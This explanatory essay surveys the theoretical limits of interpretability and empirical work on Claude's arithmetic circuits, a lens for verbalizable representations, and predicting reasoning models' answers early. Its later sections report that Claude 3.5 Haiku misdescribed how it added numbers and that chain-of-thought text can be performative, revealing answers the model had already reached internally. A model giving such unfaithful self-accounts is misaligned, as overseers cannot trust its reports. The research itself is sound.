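Writing proofs by hand is impractical for large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general procedure that in principle turns any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that represents the activity in several layers at once as a combination of a few features.

The main tests used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The procedure gave informative limits for individual layers of neurons, but not for the full model, because the errors were too large. One source of error is the proof's assumption that features act separately, when in fact they interact.

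Training the crosscoder to reduce these interactions helped. When only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer was kept, it retained 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Increasing the pressure to reduce interactions made the full reconstruction somewhat less accurate. The paper concludes that the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

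*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts a more limited guarantee on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It checks whether a mechanism found on one input also operates on nearby inputs, rather than limiting the error over all inputs. This guarantee, too, becomes looser as models get wider, with a gap of 30.2 percentage points in one of GPT-2's layers.

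## Why a shorter explanation must sometimes be wrong

For the small networks in the previous section, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees of accuracy. Better methods could reduce this loss, but not always eliminate it. Every function a computer can calculate has a shortest complete description, and any shorter description must be wrong for at least one input. The proof is short, but it is harder to determine how often a shorter description is wrong and whether the errors matter.

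### The shortest program for a function

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a function, also applies to strings of symbols. A string's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it and stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) points out that this can't be much greater than the length of the string, because a program can simply contain the string and an instruction to print it. The complexity can also be far smaller. For example, "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it.

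The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program that computes a function by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into another. How a model stores the function doesn't affect this length. For example, the modular-addition network has about 226,000 weights, but once it gets every pair right, one line of code computes the same answers.

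No procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every function. Finding a short program for a function proves that its complexity is low, but failing to find one does not prove that its complexity is high. In practice, therefore, nobody can use this measure to show that a particular large model has no short explanation.

### Why an exact explanation can't be shorter

To apply the measure, treat an explanation as a program that predicts the model's output for any input. Its error is the share of inputs for which the prediction is wrong. The proof has four steps:

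1. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of the function that the model computes.
2. Suppose an explanation shorter than K bits predicted the model's output correctly for every input.
3. That explanation would itself be a program that computes the model's function.
4. But K is the length of the shortest such program, so no shorter one can exist.

An explanation shorter than K must therefore be wrong somewhere. This is the complexity gap theorem. (If the explanation is in a different language from the one used to measure K, it has to be shorter by more than the length of the translator before the argument applies.)

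The theorem does little more than restate the definition, and it guarantees only that a shorter explanation is wrong for at least one input. Suppose a model accepts even numbers and rejects odd ones, except that it gives the opposite answer for one arbitrary 300-digit number. An exact description must include that number, which takes about 1,000 bits. The explanation "it accepts even numbers" is about 1,000 bits too short and is wrong only for that number, which nobody may ever enter. The error would matter if someone had planted the exception deliberately, but the theorem applies equally to that case and to a harmless one.

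### Counting the explanations

A counting argument shows how often short explanations fail. Suppose a model takes 10 yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so a full table of its answers takes 1,024 bits, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different tables. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁵⁰⁰ explanations of at most 500 bits, which is fewer than 2⁵⁰¹. Each explanation matches at most one table exactly, so fewer than one table in 2⁵²³ has an exact explanation of that length.

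Tolerating some errors helps, because one explanation can then serve many functions. With an error of up to 11%, it serves every function whose table differs from its predictions in at most 112 places. The number of such functions is at most 2 to the power 1,024 × H(0.11), where H is the binary entropy:

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

H(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so one explanation covers at most about 2⁵¹² functions. Covering all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions takes at least 2⁵¹² explanations, so a typical function needs an explanation of roughly 512 bits. Explanations of 500 bits or fewer reach this accuracy for fewer than one function in 2,000. For another error rate p, the length needed is roughly 1,024 × (1 − H(p)) bits.

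| Error allowed | Approximate length needed for a typical function |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 bits |
| 1% | 941 bits |
| 5% | 731 bits |
| 11% | 512 bits |
| 25% | 193 bits |
| 40% | 30 bits |
| 50% | Almost none |

Always giving the more common answer is enough for the last row.

An explanation half as long as the table can therefore be right for 89% of inputs, but only if it uses its bits as efficiently as possible. Listing half the answers and guessing the rest would be right for about 75%. The efficient version might be a 512-bit number that picks out one entry in a very long list of tables. A computer could in principle look up that entry, but a person would learn nothing from the number.

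### Typical functions and learned ones

"Typical" here means drawn at random from all possible functions. Such a function's answers follow no pattern, like the arbitrary selection of pairs that the modular-addition network memorised early in training. Functions learned from real tasks may be far more compressible. The rule for even numbers and addition modulo 113, for example, both have very short programs, even though most possible functions do not.

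A trained network is already untypical if its weights take up less space than a table of its answers. The table for a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, while a billion weights of 16 bits each take up only 16 billion bits, or about 2³⁴. An exact explanation that fits in a book would have to compress the weights much further. A 300-page book with 2,000 characters per page contains about 5 million bits, less than 1/3,000 of the size of the weights. A network that only adds numbers can easily be explained in that space, but nobody knows whether a language model can, because its Kolmogorov complexity is unknown.

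A needlessly complicated model is also weak evidence of whether its task has a simple solution. In the preprint *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) therefore relate the length of an explanation to the complexity of the task, not the model. They argue that an AI system can't perform well on a complex task and also have an explanation that is both understandable to people and completely faithful.

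They measure performance by the probability Q that the model gives to the right output. The lower this probability, the greater the model's surprise, which is −log₂ Q bits. Their main result is an inequality:

*surprise + explanation length + small correction ≥ complexity of the output given the input + constant*

The correction grows only logarithmically with the explanation's length. The complexity on the right-hand side is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input.

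The argument uses data compression. A completely faithful explanation lets someone calculate the model's probability for every output, and then assign short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones. The number of bits in the code for the right output is about the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce the output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so.

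Suppose the right output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's surprise is 1,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs about 9,000 bits, or roughly 1,280 characters at 7 bits each.

A person can easily read 1,280 characters, which points to a weakness in the argument. An output's complexity can't be much greater than its length, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. For a chatbot that writes one-page answers, that means at most about a page. The true minimum may be far longer, but the inequality doesn't show that. The required length is greater for images, which contain much more data, or if the explanation must also cover the network's internal states, which Suzuki and Wang allow by counting them as part of the output.

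Another possible weakness is that the model's surprise might account for nearly all the complexity, leaving little for the explanation. Suzuki and Wang reply that this is not true in general, but they acknowledge that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real task. They call it a "hypothesis" that tasks such as writing text are complex enough for the limit to matter. As support, they note that computers could not write well until large language models arrived.

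### Inputs, neighbourhoods and missing bits

The length of an explanation can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a model's output changes smoothly with its inputs. One can explain the model by dividing each input's range into 10 parts and listing the approximate output for every combination. This takes 1,000 entries for three inputs and 10 billion for ten.

For the least regular smooth functions, no method does fundamentally better than such a table, but many functions don't need one. The average of 100 inputs is smooth and has a one-line explanation. The table can also be shorter when the data vary in fewer ways than there are inputs. If 1,000 measurements always move together along 10 directions, the table's length grows with an exponent of 10 rather than 1,000.

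A local explanation avoids much of this growth because it only has to be accurate near one input. Suppose a credit score changes by at most 0.01 for each year of the applicant's age, and a 40-year-old scores 0.70. "About 0.70" is then accurate to within 0.02 for any otherwise identical applicant aged 38 to 42. A global explanation, which has to cover every applicant, would probably be longer.

A short local explanation works only while the neighbourhood it covers is small. Once a single value no longer describes the whole neighbourhood, the explanation needs more values, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. Local explanations that together cover every possible input amount to a global explanation, so the complexity gap theorem applies to their total length.

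Error sometimes grows exponentially with the amount of missing information, but this growth can't continue indefinitely because an error rate can't exceed 100%. An error rate that started at 0.1% and doubled with every missing bit would pass that limit after ten bits. In the table above, the error of the best explanation never exceeds 50%, however many bits are missing.

Exponential growth in error makes sense for the precision of a number, because each binary digit removed doubles the possible rounding error. If an explanation has to give ten numbers equally precisely, removing one digit from each doubles all their errors and shortens the explanation by ten bits. The growth stops when no digits are left to remove.

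### Capability and negligible error

The complexity gap theorem implies that a short explanation of a complex model has some error, but the example of the 300-digit number shows that this error can be negligible. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the much stronger conclusion that unrestricted capability, human-readable explanations and negligible error can't all be achieved together. Suzuki and Wang don't claim this either, because their result covers only completely faithful explanations, which must reproduce every probability to any desired precision. They leave limits on approximate explanations to future work.

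A more capable system is not always more complex. A program that plays perfect chess can be very short, since it needs only the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation. Perfect chess is therefore simple by Kolmogorov's measure. The program would take far too long to run, but the measure ignores running time. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation of their result and note that current models apply the same parameters many times, so they do more computing than their size suggests.

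The argument is sounder when a model's capability consists of knowing many unrelated facts. If a model correctly answers a million questions whose answers follow no rule, a complete explanation has to contain the answers. An explanation of how the model looks them up could still be short, but it would not let anyone predict what the model will answer.

### Long explanations that people can use

The chess program also shows that a short explanation can be hard to use. A person could read the program in a minute and still have no idea which move it would make. In experiments by Muggleton and colleagues on learned programs, cutting a definition from eight rules to three hardly improved people's answers. The length of a program is at best a rough measure of how hard it is for people to use.

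Suzuki and Wang need only the weaker assumption that an explanation has to be reasonably short for people to understand it, even if shortness alone is not enough. They argue that a long explanation that is easy because it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, always has a short equivalent that uses the regularity. So if no short explanation exists, no long but regular one exists either.

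This answer does not cover explanations that are long and varied but well organised. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how Olah imagines reverse compiling a neural network into code people can understand. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He contrasts this with work that only approximates what networks do in particular cases. He is optimistic because networks seem to learn meaningful features, and he thinks people could understand all of them with enough work, even if that meant inspecting every neuron.

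An operating system has too little repetition to be condensed to one page. Programmers can work with it because its parts have defined jobs, so someone fixing a fault in the file system can mostly ignore the sound drivers. A decompiled network could be useful in the same way, with short summaries at the top and exact code underneath. The summaries would still be wrong for some inputs, but a reader could check the code whenever an exception mattered. Suzuki and Wang would not count this as interpretable, because they assume people can't understand an excessively long explanation, whatever it contains. The disagreement is partly about whether understanding requires one person to grasp the whole.

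Layered code helps only if its parts can be understood separately. Olah believed that networks divide up in this way, but this was an intuition rather than a result. Even though the Max-of-K networks did only one simple task, they had a remainder that looked like noise and was hard to account for in a short proof.

Many questions about a model can be answered without explaining the whole program. An applicant refused a loan may want to know only whether earning 2,000 more a year would have changed the decision. A one-word answer can be exactly right, however complex the model is. Suzuki and Wang similarly conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use and give up complete faithfulness.

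### What feature scores can't show

Feature attribution addresses such questions by assigning one number to each input feature. A common requirement is completeness, which means the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and a baseline, such as its average output. Another is linearity, which means if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP satisfies both, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up each feature's effect along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

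*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that complete and linear feature attribution methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result applies to moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

A model with one feature shows how completeness causes the problem. Suppose it scores loan applicants by income, gives 0.7 to someone who earns 50,000, and gives 0.5 on average. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Now compare two versions of the model:

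| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 50,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution for income | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score at 51,000 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The attribution is the same in both versions, but a higher income helps in version A and hurts in version B, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether a higher income would help or hurt.

This could not happen if both versions had to be straight lines, because the attribution and the applicant's distance from the average income would determine the slope. The theorem therefore requires a rich class of models. With more than one feature, the proof also relies on linearity.

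The theorem applies only to methods that meet the two requirements, and it shows that they can fail for some models, so it does not rule out explanation in general. Running the model at 51,000 answers the applicant's question at once. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, and find that evaluating the model repeatedly can then do better than more complicated attribution methods.

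Attributions that show people how to change a decision also can't always be stable. Suppose a machine passes a safety check if its temperature is below 10 or above 20 degrees. At 14 degrees the nearest way to pass is to cool it, and at 16 degrees it is to heat it. An attribution whose sign shows which way to change the temperature must therefore be negative at 14 and positive at 16. If it changes smoothly, it is zero somewhere in between and shows no direction there, although either cooling or heating the machine enough would make it pass. If it is never zero, it must jump from negative to positive, so a tiny change in temperature reverses the direction it shows.

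Rankings of features have a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) traces it to the Rashomon effect, the existence of many models that fit the data about equally well. Suppose a dataset records both monthly and annual income. One model may rely on the monthly figure and an equally accurate one on the annual figure. No ranking can be faithful to both models, stay the same when one model replaces the other, and always place one feature above the other. The core of the proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked a formal version of it.

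An analyst can avoid the contradiction by reporting the two incomes as tied. A ranking can also be faithful to a single model if the analyst accepts that retraining may reverse it. The result therefore matters most when people treat a ranking as a fact about the world rather than about one model.

### The cost of finding an explanation

Even when a short, correct explanation exists, finding or checking it may take too much computation. Suppose a network with 50 yes-or-no inputs refuses a loan, and someone claims that 10 of the applicant's answers were enough to cause the refusal. The claim is true if the network refuses the loan whatever the other 40 answers are. Checking every combination of those 40 answers takes 2⁴⁰ runs, about a trillion.

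For a decision tree, the check is easy. It involves discarding the branches that conflict with the 10 answers and seeing whether all the remaining branches end in refusal. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

No known method is comparably quick for every neural network. A network can represent any formula built from "and", "or" and "not", with its output showing whether the formula is true. Checking whether the network gives the same answer for all inputs then means checking whether the formula is always true. This is a standard hard problem in computer science, and most researchers believe no method can solve every case quickly.

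Finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is at least as hard as determining whether the network always refuses. That set is empty exactly when the network refuses whatever its inputs are, so a quick method for finding it would also quickly show whether the network always refuses.

These are worst cases, and a particular network may have a structure that makes the check much quicker, as the Max-of-K networks did.

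## How Claude adds two numbers, and how it says it does

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024, solved an addition problem. The model's own explanation differed from the method they traced. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

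This is the method that schools teach, but the researchers found that one set of features inside the model estimates the size of the sum, another computes its last digit, and the model combines the two.

### Rewriting the model in readable parts

Each layer of a language model has a block of neurons and an attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words). Superposition makes the individual neurons hard to interpret, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a replacement model. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks using features, of which only a few are active at a time. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 are active for each token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

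The copy is imperfect, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. In a smaller test model, replacing the neurons with features changed the most likely next token in half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones. The researchers therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They add error nodes that supply the difference between the features' output and the original activity, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output through different steps.

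With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with activity 2 contributes 1 through a connection of weight 0.5. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer.

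Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph by removing whatever has little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, they scored versions of the graph by how much of the input to the important nodes each accounted for. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58. After pruning, they group similar features by hand.

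### Two paths to 95

The simplified graph for 36 + 59 contains these steps:

| Step | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | About 30, and about 59 | Ends in 6, and ends in 9 |
| Prepare to add | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Look up the pair | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

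Neither path gives the answer alone, but 95 is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The labels are approximate, and the full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

The third step is necessary because a feature is active when its total input is above a threshold, and at first that input is just the sum of a contribution from each number. Suppose a feature detected sums of 5 by being active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those two pairs have the same total input as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since they use the same four contributions. The feature would therefore also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. To avoid this, the model first detects particular pairs, such as a 6 with a 9, and then combines the pairs that have the same sum.

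To check the graph against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features to the negative of their usual activity.

| Features suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| The first number ends in 6 | The last-digit path is suppressed, the estimate near 92 mostly survives, and the model answers 98 |
| The second number ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| The approximate sizes of the numbers | The estimate is suppressed, but the last-digit path is not |
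| The pair ending in 6 and 9 | The model's answer spreads over a range of about 5 |

We would expect the answer 98 if the model added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, the second result should have been 92, but it was 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

The first result is also evidence that the model does not carry the 1. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the units, because the carried 1 raises 3 + 5 from 8 to 9. In the model, the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact when the researchers disrupted the last-digit path, so it does not seem to depend on the units result.

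The feature for a pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic questions. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives the correct year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's most likely answer changed to 1998. The model has therefore learned a step that generalises well beyond arithmetic questions, but does not mention it when asked how it adds.

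The computation can also be described in terms other than features. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models add by a version of the clock method known from small modular-addition networks. Ameisen and colleagues consider this account largely compatible with their own, but some of their important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, do not fit it. They also acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

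### What the graphs leave out

Addition is a case where the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe the published examples as a biased sample of successes. Even in these examples, they explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

They write that when the method works, an experienced researcher can spot important mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Checking that picture with interventions can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

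The graphs also don't explain attention. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. For example, they asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered B because it had picked up information from option B, but not how the model knew that 1945 was right.

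Error nodes can hide just as much. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling and capital letters in the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

Long prompts make these problems worse. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens, partly for engineering reasons. Longer prompts also tend to produce larger graphs with more steps, and the method loses information at each step. Each graph explains only one output token, but a model's reasoning may run over several paragraphs with no single decisive token.

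The replacement model can also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Interventions on the original model are therefore better evidence of how it works than the graph is.

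Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would apparently need an overwhelmingly large graph. Better tools might shrink the graph, but the team believes some of the complexity is in the model itself. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have jointly published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

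### Why the two accounts differ

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers, but it learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of their own method in its training text. Imitating those explanations doesn't require the model to describe the method it uses itself.

Carrying the 1 does give 95, but the explanation misdescribes how the model got that answer, like the program that checks only the last digit of a number but prints that it divided by two. The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine a 6 with a 9 to get the final 5. Its main errors are that it includes a carried 1, for which there is no evidence, and leaves out the model's estimate.

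The two paths take only a sentence or two to describe, much like the method the model claimed to use, so length did not prevent an accurate explanation. This is a single exchange about one sum, so it shows that such mismatches happen but not how often.

People make similar mistakes, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned its position, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with shared ideas about what usually causes it, much as the model seems to draw on common explanations of addition. They added that people often can't observe the process behind a judgment, though they can observe mental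 contents such as current sensations and plans.

A language model may likewise be able to report some of its internal states but not others. Testing this requires a way to compare its reports with its activations, the numbers its layers compute.

### Translating activations into words

A feature's label describes its activations in words, and it can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 often came next in the texts that activated it. They could correct the label to pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9 by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most subjects have no such complete list of cases, and the researchers expect labels for something like refusals to be much less reliable.

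Another approach, called a lens, uses the model's own vocabulary instead of human labels. The simplest version, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations into word scores using the calculation normally applied to the final layer. It works less well in early layers, which represent information differently. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a conversion for each layer to match the model's final output, but it tends to show the answer and skip the intermediate steps.

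Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which looks for concepts the model could put into words, whether or not it is about to. It has three steps:

1. For a given layer, calculate how a small change in its activations would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at all later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is a single matrix J for that layer.
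3. Multiply the current activations h by J, and use the model's usual output matrix W to convert the result into a probability for each token:

*probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))*

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. An activation's effect in one prompt may depend on that prompt, so averaging across prompts shows what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

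The lens gives a direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. The J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the part of the activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can describe. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

### Swapping a thought before the model reports it

In the first test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model output "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model output "Rugby".

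The researchers defined the lens by its effect on the model's output, so a link between the two is partly built in. They therefore also obtained representations of concepts without the lens, by recording the model's activations when they prompted it to write about each one. They split each representation into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. After rescaling the two parts to equal strength, they used each to replace the concept represented in the model's activations with a new one. The J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the other part.

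The J-space also affects reasoning that the model does not write down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping spider for ant changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number, and that the swaps do not work only because the spider direction already contains some information about 8.

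### Asking a model about an implanted thought

Gurnee and colleagues also adapted an earlier test of introspection. They told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked what it detected. While the model read the question, they implanted a concept by adding its direction to the activations. Across 100 concepts, the model named the right one in most trials. When the concept was "lightning", for example, the model reported lightning. It had not mentioned lightning earlier in its reply, so the implant did not simply make it repeat the word.

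When the researchers implanted the J-space part of a concept's representation, the model reported the concept nearly as often. It gave few correct reports when they implanted the part outside the J-space, even at several times the strength.

In this test, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including a claim that it had detected a thought. The results therefore show that the model can name an implanted concept, but not that it can tell whether there is one. When nothing was implanted, its most likely answer was "elephant". This was false as a report of an implanted thought, but it did reflect an internal state, because "elephant" also appeared in the lens while the model was reading the question.

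### Information the model uses without reporting

The model also uses information that does not pass through the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

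In a second experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It put line breaks in roughly the right places, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the model correctly answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties in the lens changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines. Asking a question can therefore bring information into the J-space that was not there before, so a correct answer does not show that the model used the information in the same form earlier.

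The paper's name for this arrangement comes from global workspace theory, according to which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space works similarly, but they note that the model lacks the brain's recurrent loops and take no position on whether it has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey, and the paper changed during that time, partly in response to their questions. A community article, *J-Space* (2026), questions how new the findings are, since researchers had already claimed several times to read models' thoughts, and attribution graphs had already revealed hidden reasoning steps.

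For arithmetic, the lens shows intermediate results more clearly than methods. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens in successively later layers. The model could in principle report that it got 21 first, but 21 does not reveal how the model added 4 and 17. This fits the distinction Nisbett and Wilson drew, and it may help explain why Haiku could give the right sum but not describe how it got there.

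That explanation remains uncertain, because the lens works poorly on numbers. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping one concept for another changed the model's answers to several questions about it. This worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens may not match how the model represents them. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts, so it could miss an estimate such as "near 92" even if the model could report it.

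## Written reasoning on easy and hard questions

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help to produce it, because language models generate text one token at a time and each token can depend on everything before it. This makes a chain of thought a more promising explanation than one written afterwards. It can still fail as an explanation if the answer was already determined before the model wrote any reasoning, or if the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer.

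### Three ways to predict the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early a model's final answer can be found. They mainly studied two openly available reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They cut each chain of thought off at many points and tried to predict the final answer from the part before the cut, in three ways:

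- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicts which of the four options the model will choose.
- In forced answering, the researchers end the reasoning at the cut and make the model choose an option immediately.
- A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text so far and reports which option the first model seems to have chosen. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign.

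A prediction counts as accurate if it matches the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is right.

The probe has to combine activations from all the tokens so far. For DeepSeek-R1, a probe that did this was right 88% of the time on average over the whole text, while one that used a single token's activations was right 32% of the time, not far above chance. Boppana and colleagues also trained the better design on random labels, and it scored 28%. They take this as evidence that the probe finds information already in the model rather than working out the answers itself.

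The questions came from two multiple-choice sets. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to solve.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, but the text reader could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model's answer is available internally but its text does not yet reveal it. They measured this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of the text. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

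| Difference in slope from the text reader | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answering | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answering | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS's figures on the harder questions are still more than half of its figures on MMLU, so difficulty explains only part of the gap.

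The probes may also exaggerate the contrast. Boppana and colleagues trained them on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where their average accuracy was only 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. A weaker probe could detect an answer only after the model had already reached it. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern, so weak probes can't be the whole explanation.

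### A recalled term and a corrected answer

Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU questions show the difference. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term. It then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

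The other question was about what a print command would output in Python 3. At first the probe predicted the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model discussed the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions. It corrected itself in the text, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

Changes of direction such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" also seem to reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These responses contained 0.020 changes of direction per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. However, whether a change of direction tended to come before or after a change in the probe's confidence depended on the model and the questions.

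The word "performative" may suggest more than the experiment shows. A person who is 90% sure of an answer may still have a good reason to check it, and that checking would look much like performative reasoning. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses met the strict criterion of high confidence throughout.

### The same question for a smaller model

Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. At the start of the text, a probe could predict the answers of larger models more accurately. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text. The gap between the probe and the text reader was also smaller in the smaller models, particularly in the first half.

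A more capable model may therefore write reasoning that reveals less about how it answered a given question, because it no longer needs to work out the answer in writing. The trend is not perfectly regular, since the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, and the full DeepSeek-R1's text caught up with its probe faster than the smaller models' text did.

Boppana and colleagues suggest that training explains much of this. Training mostly rewards reasoning models for correct answers, which encourages relevant and accurate text but does little to discourage them from continuing after they reach the answer.

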